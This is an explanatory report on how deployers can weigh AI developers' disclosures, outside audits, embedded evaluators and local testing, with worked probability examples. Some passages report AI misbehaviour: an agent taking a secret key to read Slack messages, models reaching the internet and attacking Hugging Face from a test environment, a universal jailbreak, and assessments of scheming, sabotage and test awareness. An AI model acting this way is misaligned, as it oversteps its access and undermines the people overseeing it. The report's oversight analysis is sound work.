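*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the main developers disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its distribution and use. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these prepared their own transparency reports. For the other six, the researchers gathered public information, using AI agents to help with the search and checking the agents' findings by hand. The companies could then respond and improve their disclosures.

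The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle, and the team suggests that such companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the economic effects of that use. They disclosed more about their evaluations, but often not enough for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately reported train-test overlap, which is how much of a test had already appeared in the training data. A model may do well on questions that were in its training data without being able to answer new ones.

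The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not strictly comparable. Stanford CRFM's web page *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team updated the indicators, made several of them stricter, and added companies it had not scored before, such as xAI. Adding companies does not explain why Meta lost 29 points or Mistral 37, though the stricter indicators might explain part of those drops. Some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

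The 2025 edition of the Index seems to be the latest. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, was still reporting it in October 2026 and warned that the criteria had changed. The article also notes that the Index measures disclosure, not quality, so a company with a low score may have an excellent model.

### How to read silence

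Since George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), economists have studied whether buyers can infer anything from what sellers leave out. The paper describes what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Its main example is used cars, but the analysis also applies to a developer selling hiring software.

Suppose half of all hiring tools are sound and worth £50,000 to an employer, and the other half are worthless. A sound tool costs its vendor £30,000 to provide, and a worthless one £5,000. Employers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, £25,000. At that price the vendors of sound tools lose money and leave the market. Employers then realise that only worthless tools are left and stop buying, although both employer and vendor would have gained from the sale of a sound tool at £40,000.

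Akerlof noted that guarantees, brand names and licensing can prevent this. Standard AI contracts mostly don't include guarantees, and few places license AI models the way they license doctors, so buyers rely heavily on brand names.

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that the problem can also solve itself if sellers can prove how good their product is. Imagine four vendors whose tools wrongly reject 1%, 2%, 3% and 6% of good applicants. If nobody publishes anything, buyers assume the average, 3%, so the vendors at 1% and 2% do better by publishing their results. The remaining two average 4.5%, so the vendor at 3% publishes as well. Only the worst vendor is still silent, and buyers can infer that its tool is the worst. Sellers end up disclosing everything without any law, because buyers assume the worst about any seller who stays silent.

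This requires that disclosure is free, that buyers can verify it, and that they expect it. None of these holds very well in AI.

Disclosure has drawbacks even for a developer with a good product, because rivals and attackers can read the documents too. Nearly all the large developers say little about training data, so our employer can't infer much from one developer's silence about it. It would be more suspicious if a vendor omitted something that all its competitors publish.

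Buyers often cannot verify what they read. If anyone can claim a 1% error rate without proof, a vendor with a 6% error rate will claim it too, and an honest vendor gains nothing by publishing its real rate. Penalties for lying help. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not cover claims about hiring.

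Buyers also have to notice that something is missing and hold it against the seller. In laboratory experiments published by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin in 2021, people who received no information were not suspicious enough, and those with bad news to hide took advantage of this. The Transparency Index provides weak evidence that companies disclose more when buyers demand it. Wan and colleagues found that the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. But 13 companies are too few to prove much, and business customers may need more documentation to make the product work.

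Ronald Dye pointed out in a 1985 paper on disclosure by company managers that outsiders may not know whether a silent manager has any information to disclose. Managers with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for managers who have nothing to disclose.

Suppose half of all hiring tools are biased against applicants from some region, and half of the vendors have tested for this. Among 100 vendors, 25 will have tested and found no bias, and they publish the result. The other 75 are silent, for three different reasons:

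- 25 tested, found bias and are hiding it.
- 25 have a biased tool but never looked.
- 25 have an unbiased tool but never looked.

So 50 of the 75 silent vendors have a biased tool, and silence raises the chance of bias from 50% to 67%, although only a third of the silent vendors are hiding anything. If 90 of the 100 vendors had tested, 45 would publish good results, and 50 of the 55 silent ones (91%) would have a biased tool. How much silence should worry our employer therefore depends on how many vendors normally run the test. Silence about train-test overlap is hard to interpret because some developers may never have measured it.

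In Dye's model, whether a manager has the information is a matter of chance, but a developer can choose not to look. A vendor who would have to admit to a bad result may prefer not to run the test. The employer should ask directly whether anyone has tested for regional bias. If the answer is no, the vendor is not hiding a bad result, but the tool may still be biased, and somebody should test it before it rejects anyone.

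### Publishing only the best result

A developer can also mislead with correct results. Suppose a system fails on 1% of items. Its chance of getting through a test of 100 random items without a failure is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the developer runs five such tests, with fresh items each time, the chance that all five show at least one failure is 0.63^5, or about 10%. So the developer has about a 90% chance of getting at least one perfect test to publish.

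This greatly affects what the reader can learn. Suppose the employer thinks the system's failure rate is equally likely to be 1%, which would be too high, or 0.1%, which would be acceptable. If the rate is 0.1%, the system would pass a single test 90% of the time and would almost certainly pass at least one of five.

| What the developer did | Chance that the system is the worse kind |
|---|---|
| Before any test | 50% |
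| Ran one test, which was perfect | 29% |
| Ran five tests and published a perfect one | 47% |
| Ran five tests and published all five, all perfect | 1% |

An employer that sees one perfect test result cannot tell whether its situation is the one in the second row or the third. If it is the third, the employer has learned almost nothing from the test.

A developer can publish overly favorable results without being dishonest. When a team gets a bad result, it may suspect a fault in the test, find one and run the test again. Such faults do occur, as in OpenAI's misconfigured HealthBench runs. But if the team looks for faults only when a result is disappointing, its published results will be too good on average. The team can also choose among several versions of the model, wordings of the instructions, and earlier models for comparison. Medical researchers register a trial before it starts so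 that readers can later check whether anything was left out. An AI developer could do the same by committing to a list of tests in advance and publishing every result.

### What to ask the developer

Our employer should put its remaining questions to the vendor, and ask the vendor to pass on to the developer those it can't answer. It needs to know four things:

- What did you run? The employer should ask for the exact version, the settings, which safeguards were on, and how many times the developer ran each test. It should also ask whether any test used applications like its own.
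- What failed? A few examples can be more useful than a rate. OpenAI describes a case in which Astra, asked to investigate duplicate notifications, took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. A manager who reads that will think harder about which systems the software can reach.
- What changed afterwards? If the developer altered the model after a failure, it should explain whether it then tested the model on new items. A model may pass the old ones because its developer trained it on them, and still fail on similar ones.
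- What did you leave out? This covers tests that the developer ran but did not report, tests it planned and dropped, and risks that nobody examined.

The employer should get the answers in writing from a named person and try to put the most important ones in the contract. A vendor that is sure its software does not mark down applicants from one region risks little by promising this. A vendor that refuses may have found a problem, or its lawyers may be cautious because the result also depends on how the employer uses the software. The employer can't tell which from the refusal, so it will need evidence from someone other than the vendor.

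## Checking what lies behind the documents

Our employer now needs someone other than the vendor to check the claims that matter to its decision. That person can only check what the developer lets them see. For example, testing the public version of Astra won't show whether OpenAI trained it for one of the cheating tests in its system card. Someone would have to search the training data to find out.

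In an audit, a qualified outside party uses non-public information to check stated claims or compliance with stated standards. An ordinary employer is unlikely to persuade a leading developer to submit to an audit, but it can read others' audits. How much it can rely on them depends largely on what the auditors saw.

### Degrees of access

| What the outsider can use | What this can confirm | What it cannot confirm |
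|---|---|---|
| The public product | That a particular failure happens in the version on sale | That other failures do not happen, or how the developer trained the model |
| Unreleased versions, or versions without safeguards | What the model can do, and how it compares with earlier ones | That the version customers get will behave in the same way |
| Internals, such as intermediate versions and the model's unedited reasoning | How behaviour changed in training, and whether the reasoning contains something the answer left out | That the reasoning is complete |
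| Records, such as training data, code, logs and incident files | Whether the developer did what it claims to have done | Anything that nobody recorded, or that the developer did not hand over |
| Staff | What the records omit, and which records to ask for | Anything that staff do not know or will not discuss |

An outsider may have one kind of access without the kinds above it. Most outside testing of new models falls in the second row and tends to be short. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

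When evaluators have only a few days, they can compare a model with its predecessors more easily than they can show that it is safe. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison (*Scheming research*).

Outsiders may also test a different version from the one customers get. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak (a general way round the safeguards) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

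Records can settle questions that tests cannot, provided that the records are complete. When METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit organisation, investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI. According to Reuters, they spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had left after two days, they would have based their report on the incomplete set. There was also too much material for people to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which the team considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

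Talking to staff helps an assessor find out what to ask for. By June, for example, an OpenAI team had already seen models reaching the open internet. An assessor who had lunch with that team that month would have known which logs to request, while one who read only the official test results might not have known to ask for them.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

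| Level | What the auditor does | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mostly assesses one system | A baseline for all frontier developers, equal to the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
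| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted about the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

If our employer reads a favourable AAL-1 audit, it should remember that the conclusions depend on the developer having told the auditor the truth. At AAL-2, the auditor itself checks more of the developer's claims.

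AAL-2 corrects for another weakness of testing a model alone. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging the risk from a whole organisation by examining one part of it. An auditor who had examined only OpenAI's models before the attack on Hugging Face might never have looked at the test environment that failed to contain them.

The length of an audit depends on what it covers. The paper recommends periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, and further reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor anything that can change from day to day, such as a model's configuration.

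If the top two levels are not yet feasible, no auditor can currently rule out serious deception by a developer determined to mislead it. Some of the paper's co-authors work for Apollo, METR and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and would have more work if auditing became normal. This conflict of interest calls for some caution about their case for more auditing, but it makes their admission about the top two levels more credible.

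### Evaluators inside the developer

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Outsiders who work this way are called embedded evaluators, or embedded assessors.

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation on 18 September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic said that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so that they can observe models during training, follow decisions about them, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. It also acknowledged that no standards exist for what these evaluators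 should see or how they should report it. The arrangement is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that it will announce other evaluators.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The newsletter thezvi quotes many of the terms.

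| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it can talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward | Covers one run, and is narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce, a non-profit laboratory | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | May not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
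| Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models | Models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access would not be comparable to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027.

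A reader of the final report can therefore see some of the gaps. This is very useful, because a reader who knows that OpenAI refused access to certain tests can give less weight to the conclusions that depend on those tests.

### Apollo's terms

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will use the word "subversion" for a model's covert attempts to work against its developers, and will assess four claims:

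- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI was using them internally.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

To check the first claim, Apollo needs training data and the rewards that models received. To check the second, it needs the models themselves and enough computing power to test them. The third is harder to check because Apollo has to show that something did not happen. Apollo can search OpenAI's records, but UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed models and periods. Even for those models and periods, finding nothing is reassuring only if the fourth claim is also true, since Apollo might overlook an attempt that left no visible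 reasoning.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest which employees to interview, but OpenAI decides. If other employees approach the assessors, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

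Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it (confirms it on the record) or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring tool was off for a week in March, Apollo might be able to confirm this from the logs. If OpenAI declines to attest to a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

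Such a rule is reasonable because the engineer may have misremembered, and a company has a legitimate interest in keeping office gossip out of print. But a reader who learns that OpenAI declined an attestation cannot tell whether the information was wrong, secret or embarrassing. The sensible response is to treat the affected claim as unproven for now, without assuming the worst.

Critics objected to the terms as soon as OpenAI announced them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. The newsletter thezvi welcomed the assessments but pointed out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. It also reported that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing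 information in an outside collaboration. Justified or not, the dismissals will probably make some of their former colleagues more careful about what they tell an assessor. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### What readers learn from a redacted report

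A redacted report may justify a conclusion for its author without justifying it for anyone else. The thresholds from earlier help show why.

Suppose an assessor investigates whether the hiring software marks down applicants from one region. At first, the assessor and the employer both put the chance of this at 20%. The assessor then reads the training records and test logs, and lowers its estimate to 1%. It publishes this conclusion, but the developer has removed the logs from the report.

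The employer has to judge the assessor instead of the logs. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the assessor's reasoning is sound, in which case 1% is right. If the reasoning is unsound, the employer has learned nothing and is back at 20%. Its own estimate is therefore

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

Our employer, whose threshold is 10%, can go ahead. The second employer, which already has a good alternative, has a threshold of 2%. It could approve the software if it had read the logs and agreed with the assessor about them, but it cannot approve it based on the published report alone. To get below 2%, it would have to be about 95% sure that the assessor's reasoning was sound.

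It therefore matters whether assessors can discuss what they left out. If an assessor can write that the redactions cover only suppliers' names, the employer may be willing to raise its 90%. In an earlier pilot, between July and August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose even that it had done so. They had found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its safeguards in use, but they had not verified the fixes.

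Someone reading that summary could not tell whether anything was missing, but they could still learn that the monitoring system had been flawed, because OpenAI had little reason to invent flaws. A redacted report is usually more convincing when it contains bad news about the developer than when it contains good news.

Some readers get more information than the public does. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, including what it learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee could then act on a problem that customers have never heard of, but customers would have to trust it to do so.

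### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A trusted reviewer can narrow this gap by reading the hidden parts and publishing an opinion. METR did this for Anthropic's October 2025 pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR could read the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and ask for further information. It agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of Anthropic's argument.

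In 2026 METR came to a similar conclusion about the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought that the alignment tests could have missed some less serious misbehaviour, and that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened their results. Some of METR's confidence came from customers having already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a customer deciding whether to adopt it on launch day would not have had.

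Readers learn more from METR's disagreements than from a bare endorsement, because they can see which parts of the argument the conclusion depends on. But a reviewer who works from a developer's report has to accept much of its account of the facts. The reviewer can judge whether the tests, as described, support the conclusion. To find out whether the developer ran them as described, someone has to look at the records.

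### Who controls what evaluators publish

Amodei had said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, according to one of them. The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals.

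Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

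These replies leave companies a fair amount of room to influence reports. A company with the right to approve reports has editorial control, even if it intends to use that right only until it knows the evaluator better. Trade secrets are also hard to separate from safety information, because details of how a developer trained a model may be both.

A developer can influence a report without having any formal right over it. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they also acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had affected their judgement in writing and redacting the report.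 Other outside investigators would feel the same pressure if they hoped to be invited back.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). This is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use. But in the meantime, deployers go on using the system without knowing about the flaw.

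### Payment, other business and selection

Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work. Anthropic says the work is too urgent to wait for other arrangements, but in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter with minimum conditions for independence. They wrote that evaluators should not belong to AI developers, have other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on their findings.

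Accenture seems to fail the second condition, because it also has an agreement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools in large companies. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this. Faculty's staff may be scrupulous, but Accenture, their parent company, will find it easier to sell Claude if they conclude that it is safe.

METR and Transluce accept no payment from developers for such work, which removes one problem, but others remain. METR has disclosed that its free use of models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers, that it shares a building with some of their staff, and that some of its people have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. According to press reports relayed by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned down the takeover.

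Some of these ties are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, one of the researchers behind the RobotCorp trial, told NPR that people with enough expertise have usually met during their careers. If a regulator accepted only assessors who had never met anyone from a leading developer, those assessors might not know where to look for problems.

The developers' power to choose their assessors seems a more serious problem. OpenAI picked all four organisations and must approve the individuals whom Transluce sends. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as any company would want to do before showing outsiders its most valuable secrets. But an organisation that expects a developer to choose assessors again next year has a reason to please the developer, even if nobody mentions it.

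Companies in most industries choose their own financial auditors too, and countries have dealt with this by supervising the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AI: a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, standard terms so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also recommend exploring ways for someone other than the developer to pay the auditor.

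### What authorities can compel

The checks described so far depend on the developer's consent, but the European Commission can act without it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to use Article 91 of the AI Act to require the developer of a general-purpose model to supply its documentation and any other information needed to check that the developer complies with the law. If that information is not enough, or if there is reason to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses, or supplies misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

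American authorities have weaker powers. NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no law required outside evaluations. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, but only from 2028. The Frontier Act, proposed in Congress, would require yearly compliance audits of larger developers, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

Two Californian bills concern the people who would do the checking. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would require auditors of AI systems to enrol with the state and would let the public report auditors' misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in court. Certification would have been voluntary, and neither text would have given auditors access to an unwilling developer.

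California can also get information by suing, since parties to a lawsuit can normally demand relevant documents from each other. Its attorney general has cited 80 incidents in the suit against OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But lawsuits are slow and usually begin after something has gone wrong.

Nobody can enforce the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but the one-page text does not specify how. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of keeping to the accord. The accord may have helped bring about these four assessments, which are better than none. But OpenAI chose the assessors, agreed the scope with them and can decide not to renew the arrangement, whereas developers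 must answer the Commission's questions even if they don't like them.

Deployers cannot use the Commission's powers or read everything the Commission collects. They still benefit indirectly, because a developer that might have to show its records to an authority has a stronger reason to describe them accurately to everyone else.

### Relying on someone else's audit

A deployer with no access of its own can get a good deal out of an audit by working through it in this order:

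1. Write down the claim on which the decision depends, and look for the passage in the audit that supports it. If there is none, the audit may be excellent but it does not help with this decision.
2. Check that the auditor examined the version, settings and safeguards that the deployer will use, and note the date.
3. List what the auditor saw and compare it with what the claim requires. A claim about training data needs access to the data, so tests of the finished model are not enough.
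4. Look for refused requests, redactions and missing attestations, and for the auditor's view of how they affected the conclusion. If the report does not mention any, ask the auditor whether it would have been free to disclose them.
5. Find out who paid the auditor, who chose it, and what other business it has with the developer.
6. Estimate the chance that the auditor's reasoning is sound, work out the remaining doubt as in the example above, and compare it with the threshold for the decision.
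7. If the doubt is still too great, ask for the one piece of evidence that would reduce it most. An auditor who cannot publish a log may be able to answer a single question about it in confidence, if the developer agrees.

The sixth step involves guesswork, so it helps to check whether the decision would change if the 90% were 80%. For our employer, the doubt would rise from 2.9% to 4.8%, still below its 10% threshold, so it need not spend a week investigating the auditor.

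That example assumed an audit of regional bias in hiring software. None of OpenAI's four assessments covers this, so our employer could not use them to get past the first step. It will have to test the software on job applications like the ones it receives.

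## Testing the system in its own setting

The developer's tests cannot show how well the hiring software will work for our employer, because the developer has never seen the employer's applicants or recruiters. The vendor has also added instructions and connected the model to a database of applicants, so the developer has not tested the system the employer will use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, urge policymakers to focus on the deployed system and its application, not just the model.

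Hospitals have more experience with this problem than most deployers, and some have published the results of testing a supplier's software on their own patients.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by the time researchers at the University of Michigan checked it against their own records.

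The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed the sepsis in 1,709 of them (67%), even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already treated promptly.

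*Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan, explains that Epic's figures differed from Michigan's because the two defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them, which is little help to a clinician who has missed a case. Michigan used a definition closer to the government's and ignored any alert that came after a clinician had acted.

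Michigan could not have predicted the system's performance from other hospitals' results either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside studies of this first version found AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). It did better than the first version at all four. Its AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which compares well with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The sites still differed in ways that matter to anyone setting up the model.

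| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Chance that a patient with an alert has sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis patients with no usable score in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's alert score of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of the sepsis cases in the study. The study left out the 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients who became ill before they had a blood count, which the model needs to give a reliable score in the first hour. With those patients included, the model would have caught about 42 of every 100 patients with sepsis at Michigan.

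### How many hospitals test locally

According to ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, 82% of American hospitals using predictive models in 2024 said they had evaluated at least some of them for accuracy, and 71% said they had evaluated all or most. Another 15% did not know whether they had.

A hospital that says it "evaluated" a model may only have read the vendor's report. When researchers asked more precisely, the figures were lower. Healthcare Dive reported that, in a study published in January 2025, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them locally for bias. Hospitals with more money and expertise were more likely to test, according to the University of Minnesota, where the lead author works. The others tend to buy off-the-shelf software, so they often have the greatest need for local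 tests but the least ability to run them.

Hospitals now have more to test. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than twice the share a year earlier. The most common use is writing clinical notes from recordings of appointments. Doctors can disagree about whether a note is good enough, whereas a sepsis alert is either right or wrong, so a hospital has to decide what counts as a failed note before it can measure how often the system fails.

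### What a clean run supports

Suppose our employer tests the hiring software on some applications and it makes no mistakes. How low a failure rate can the employer claim?

If a system's true failure rate is p, and the tests are independent and resemble real use, its chance of getting through n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Getting through 100 tests without a failure is weak evidence that p is below 1%, because a system with a 1% failure rate would do so 37% of the time. That system would get through 299 tests just under 5% of the time, so after 299 tests without a failure, statisticians say with 95% confidence that p is below 1%.

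For any small p, the number of tests needed is the n that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. Conversely, after n clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

A single failure makes the claim harder to support, because the employer must then calculate the probability that a system with failure rate p would fail at most once in n tests. This changes the 3 in the formula to about 4.74.

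| Claim about the failure rate | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,400 |
| Below 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

The employer should choose the column before it starts testing. If it plans 299 tests but extends them to 473 when it sees one failure, a system with a 1% failure rate has a 7.6% chance, rather than 5%, of passing at either stage.

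A low failure rate can still mean many failures. If a company uses a system for 10,000 tasks a day and has shown that the system fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, there could still be almost 10 failures a day on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on the task. It would hardly matter if the failures were awkward sentences in job advertisements, but it would matter if they were invented symptoms in patients' notes.

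Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that the 95% usually means that software whose failure rate is worse than the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. If nearly every hiring tool on the market were bad, most of the tools that passed would be bad ones that passed by chance. To get the probability it needs for its decision, the employer also has to consider what it believed before the tests.

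### Why testing cannot support the strictest claims

Designers of aircraft controls and similar systems may have to show a failure rate below one in a billion per hour. By the 3/n rule, that takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 34 years, and nobody could change the software in the meantime.

Two papers published in 1993 concluded that testing alone cannot justify such claims. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also examined two possible ways around the problem. Engineers can record how failures become rarer as they fix bugs and project the trend forward, but Butler and Finelli found that these "reliability growth" models still need far too much testing. Engineers can also have separate teams write versions of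 a program that check each other. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 tasks, and their failures are independent, both fail on the same task only once in a million. Butler and Finelli identified independence as the key assumption. It can easily be wrong, because a task that is difficult for one team is often difficult for the other.

Our employer could make the same mistake about its recruiter. If she and the software each overlook one good applicant in 100, the employer can't assume that both will overlook only one in 10,000, because a CV in an unfamiliar format may confuse both.

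*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argued that requirements like these often exceed what engineers can achieve, and even more often exceed what they can demonstrate. A system may well be that reliable without anyone being able to prove it in advance. Even a long run of tests without a failure gives little assurance that an equally long run will follow. If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after n tests without a failure, the chance that the next n also pass is (n + 1) / (2n + 1), which is only slightly better than even when n is large.

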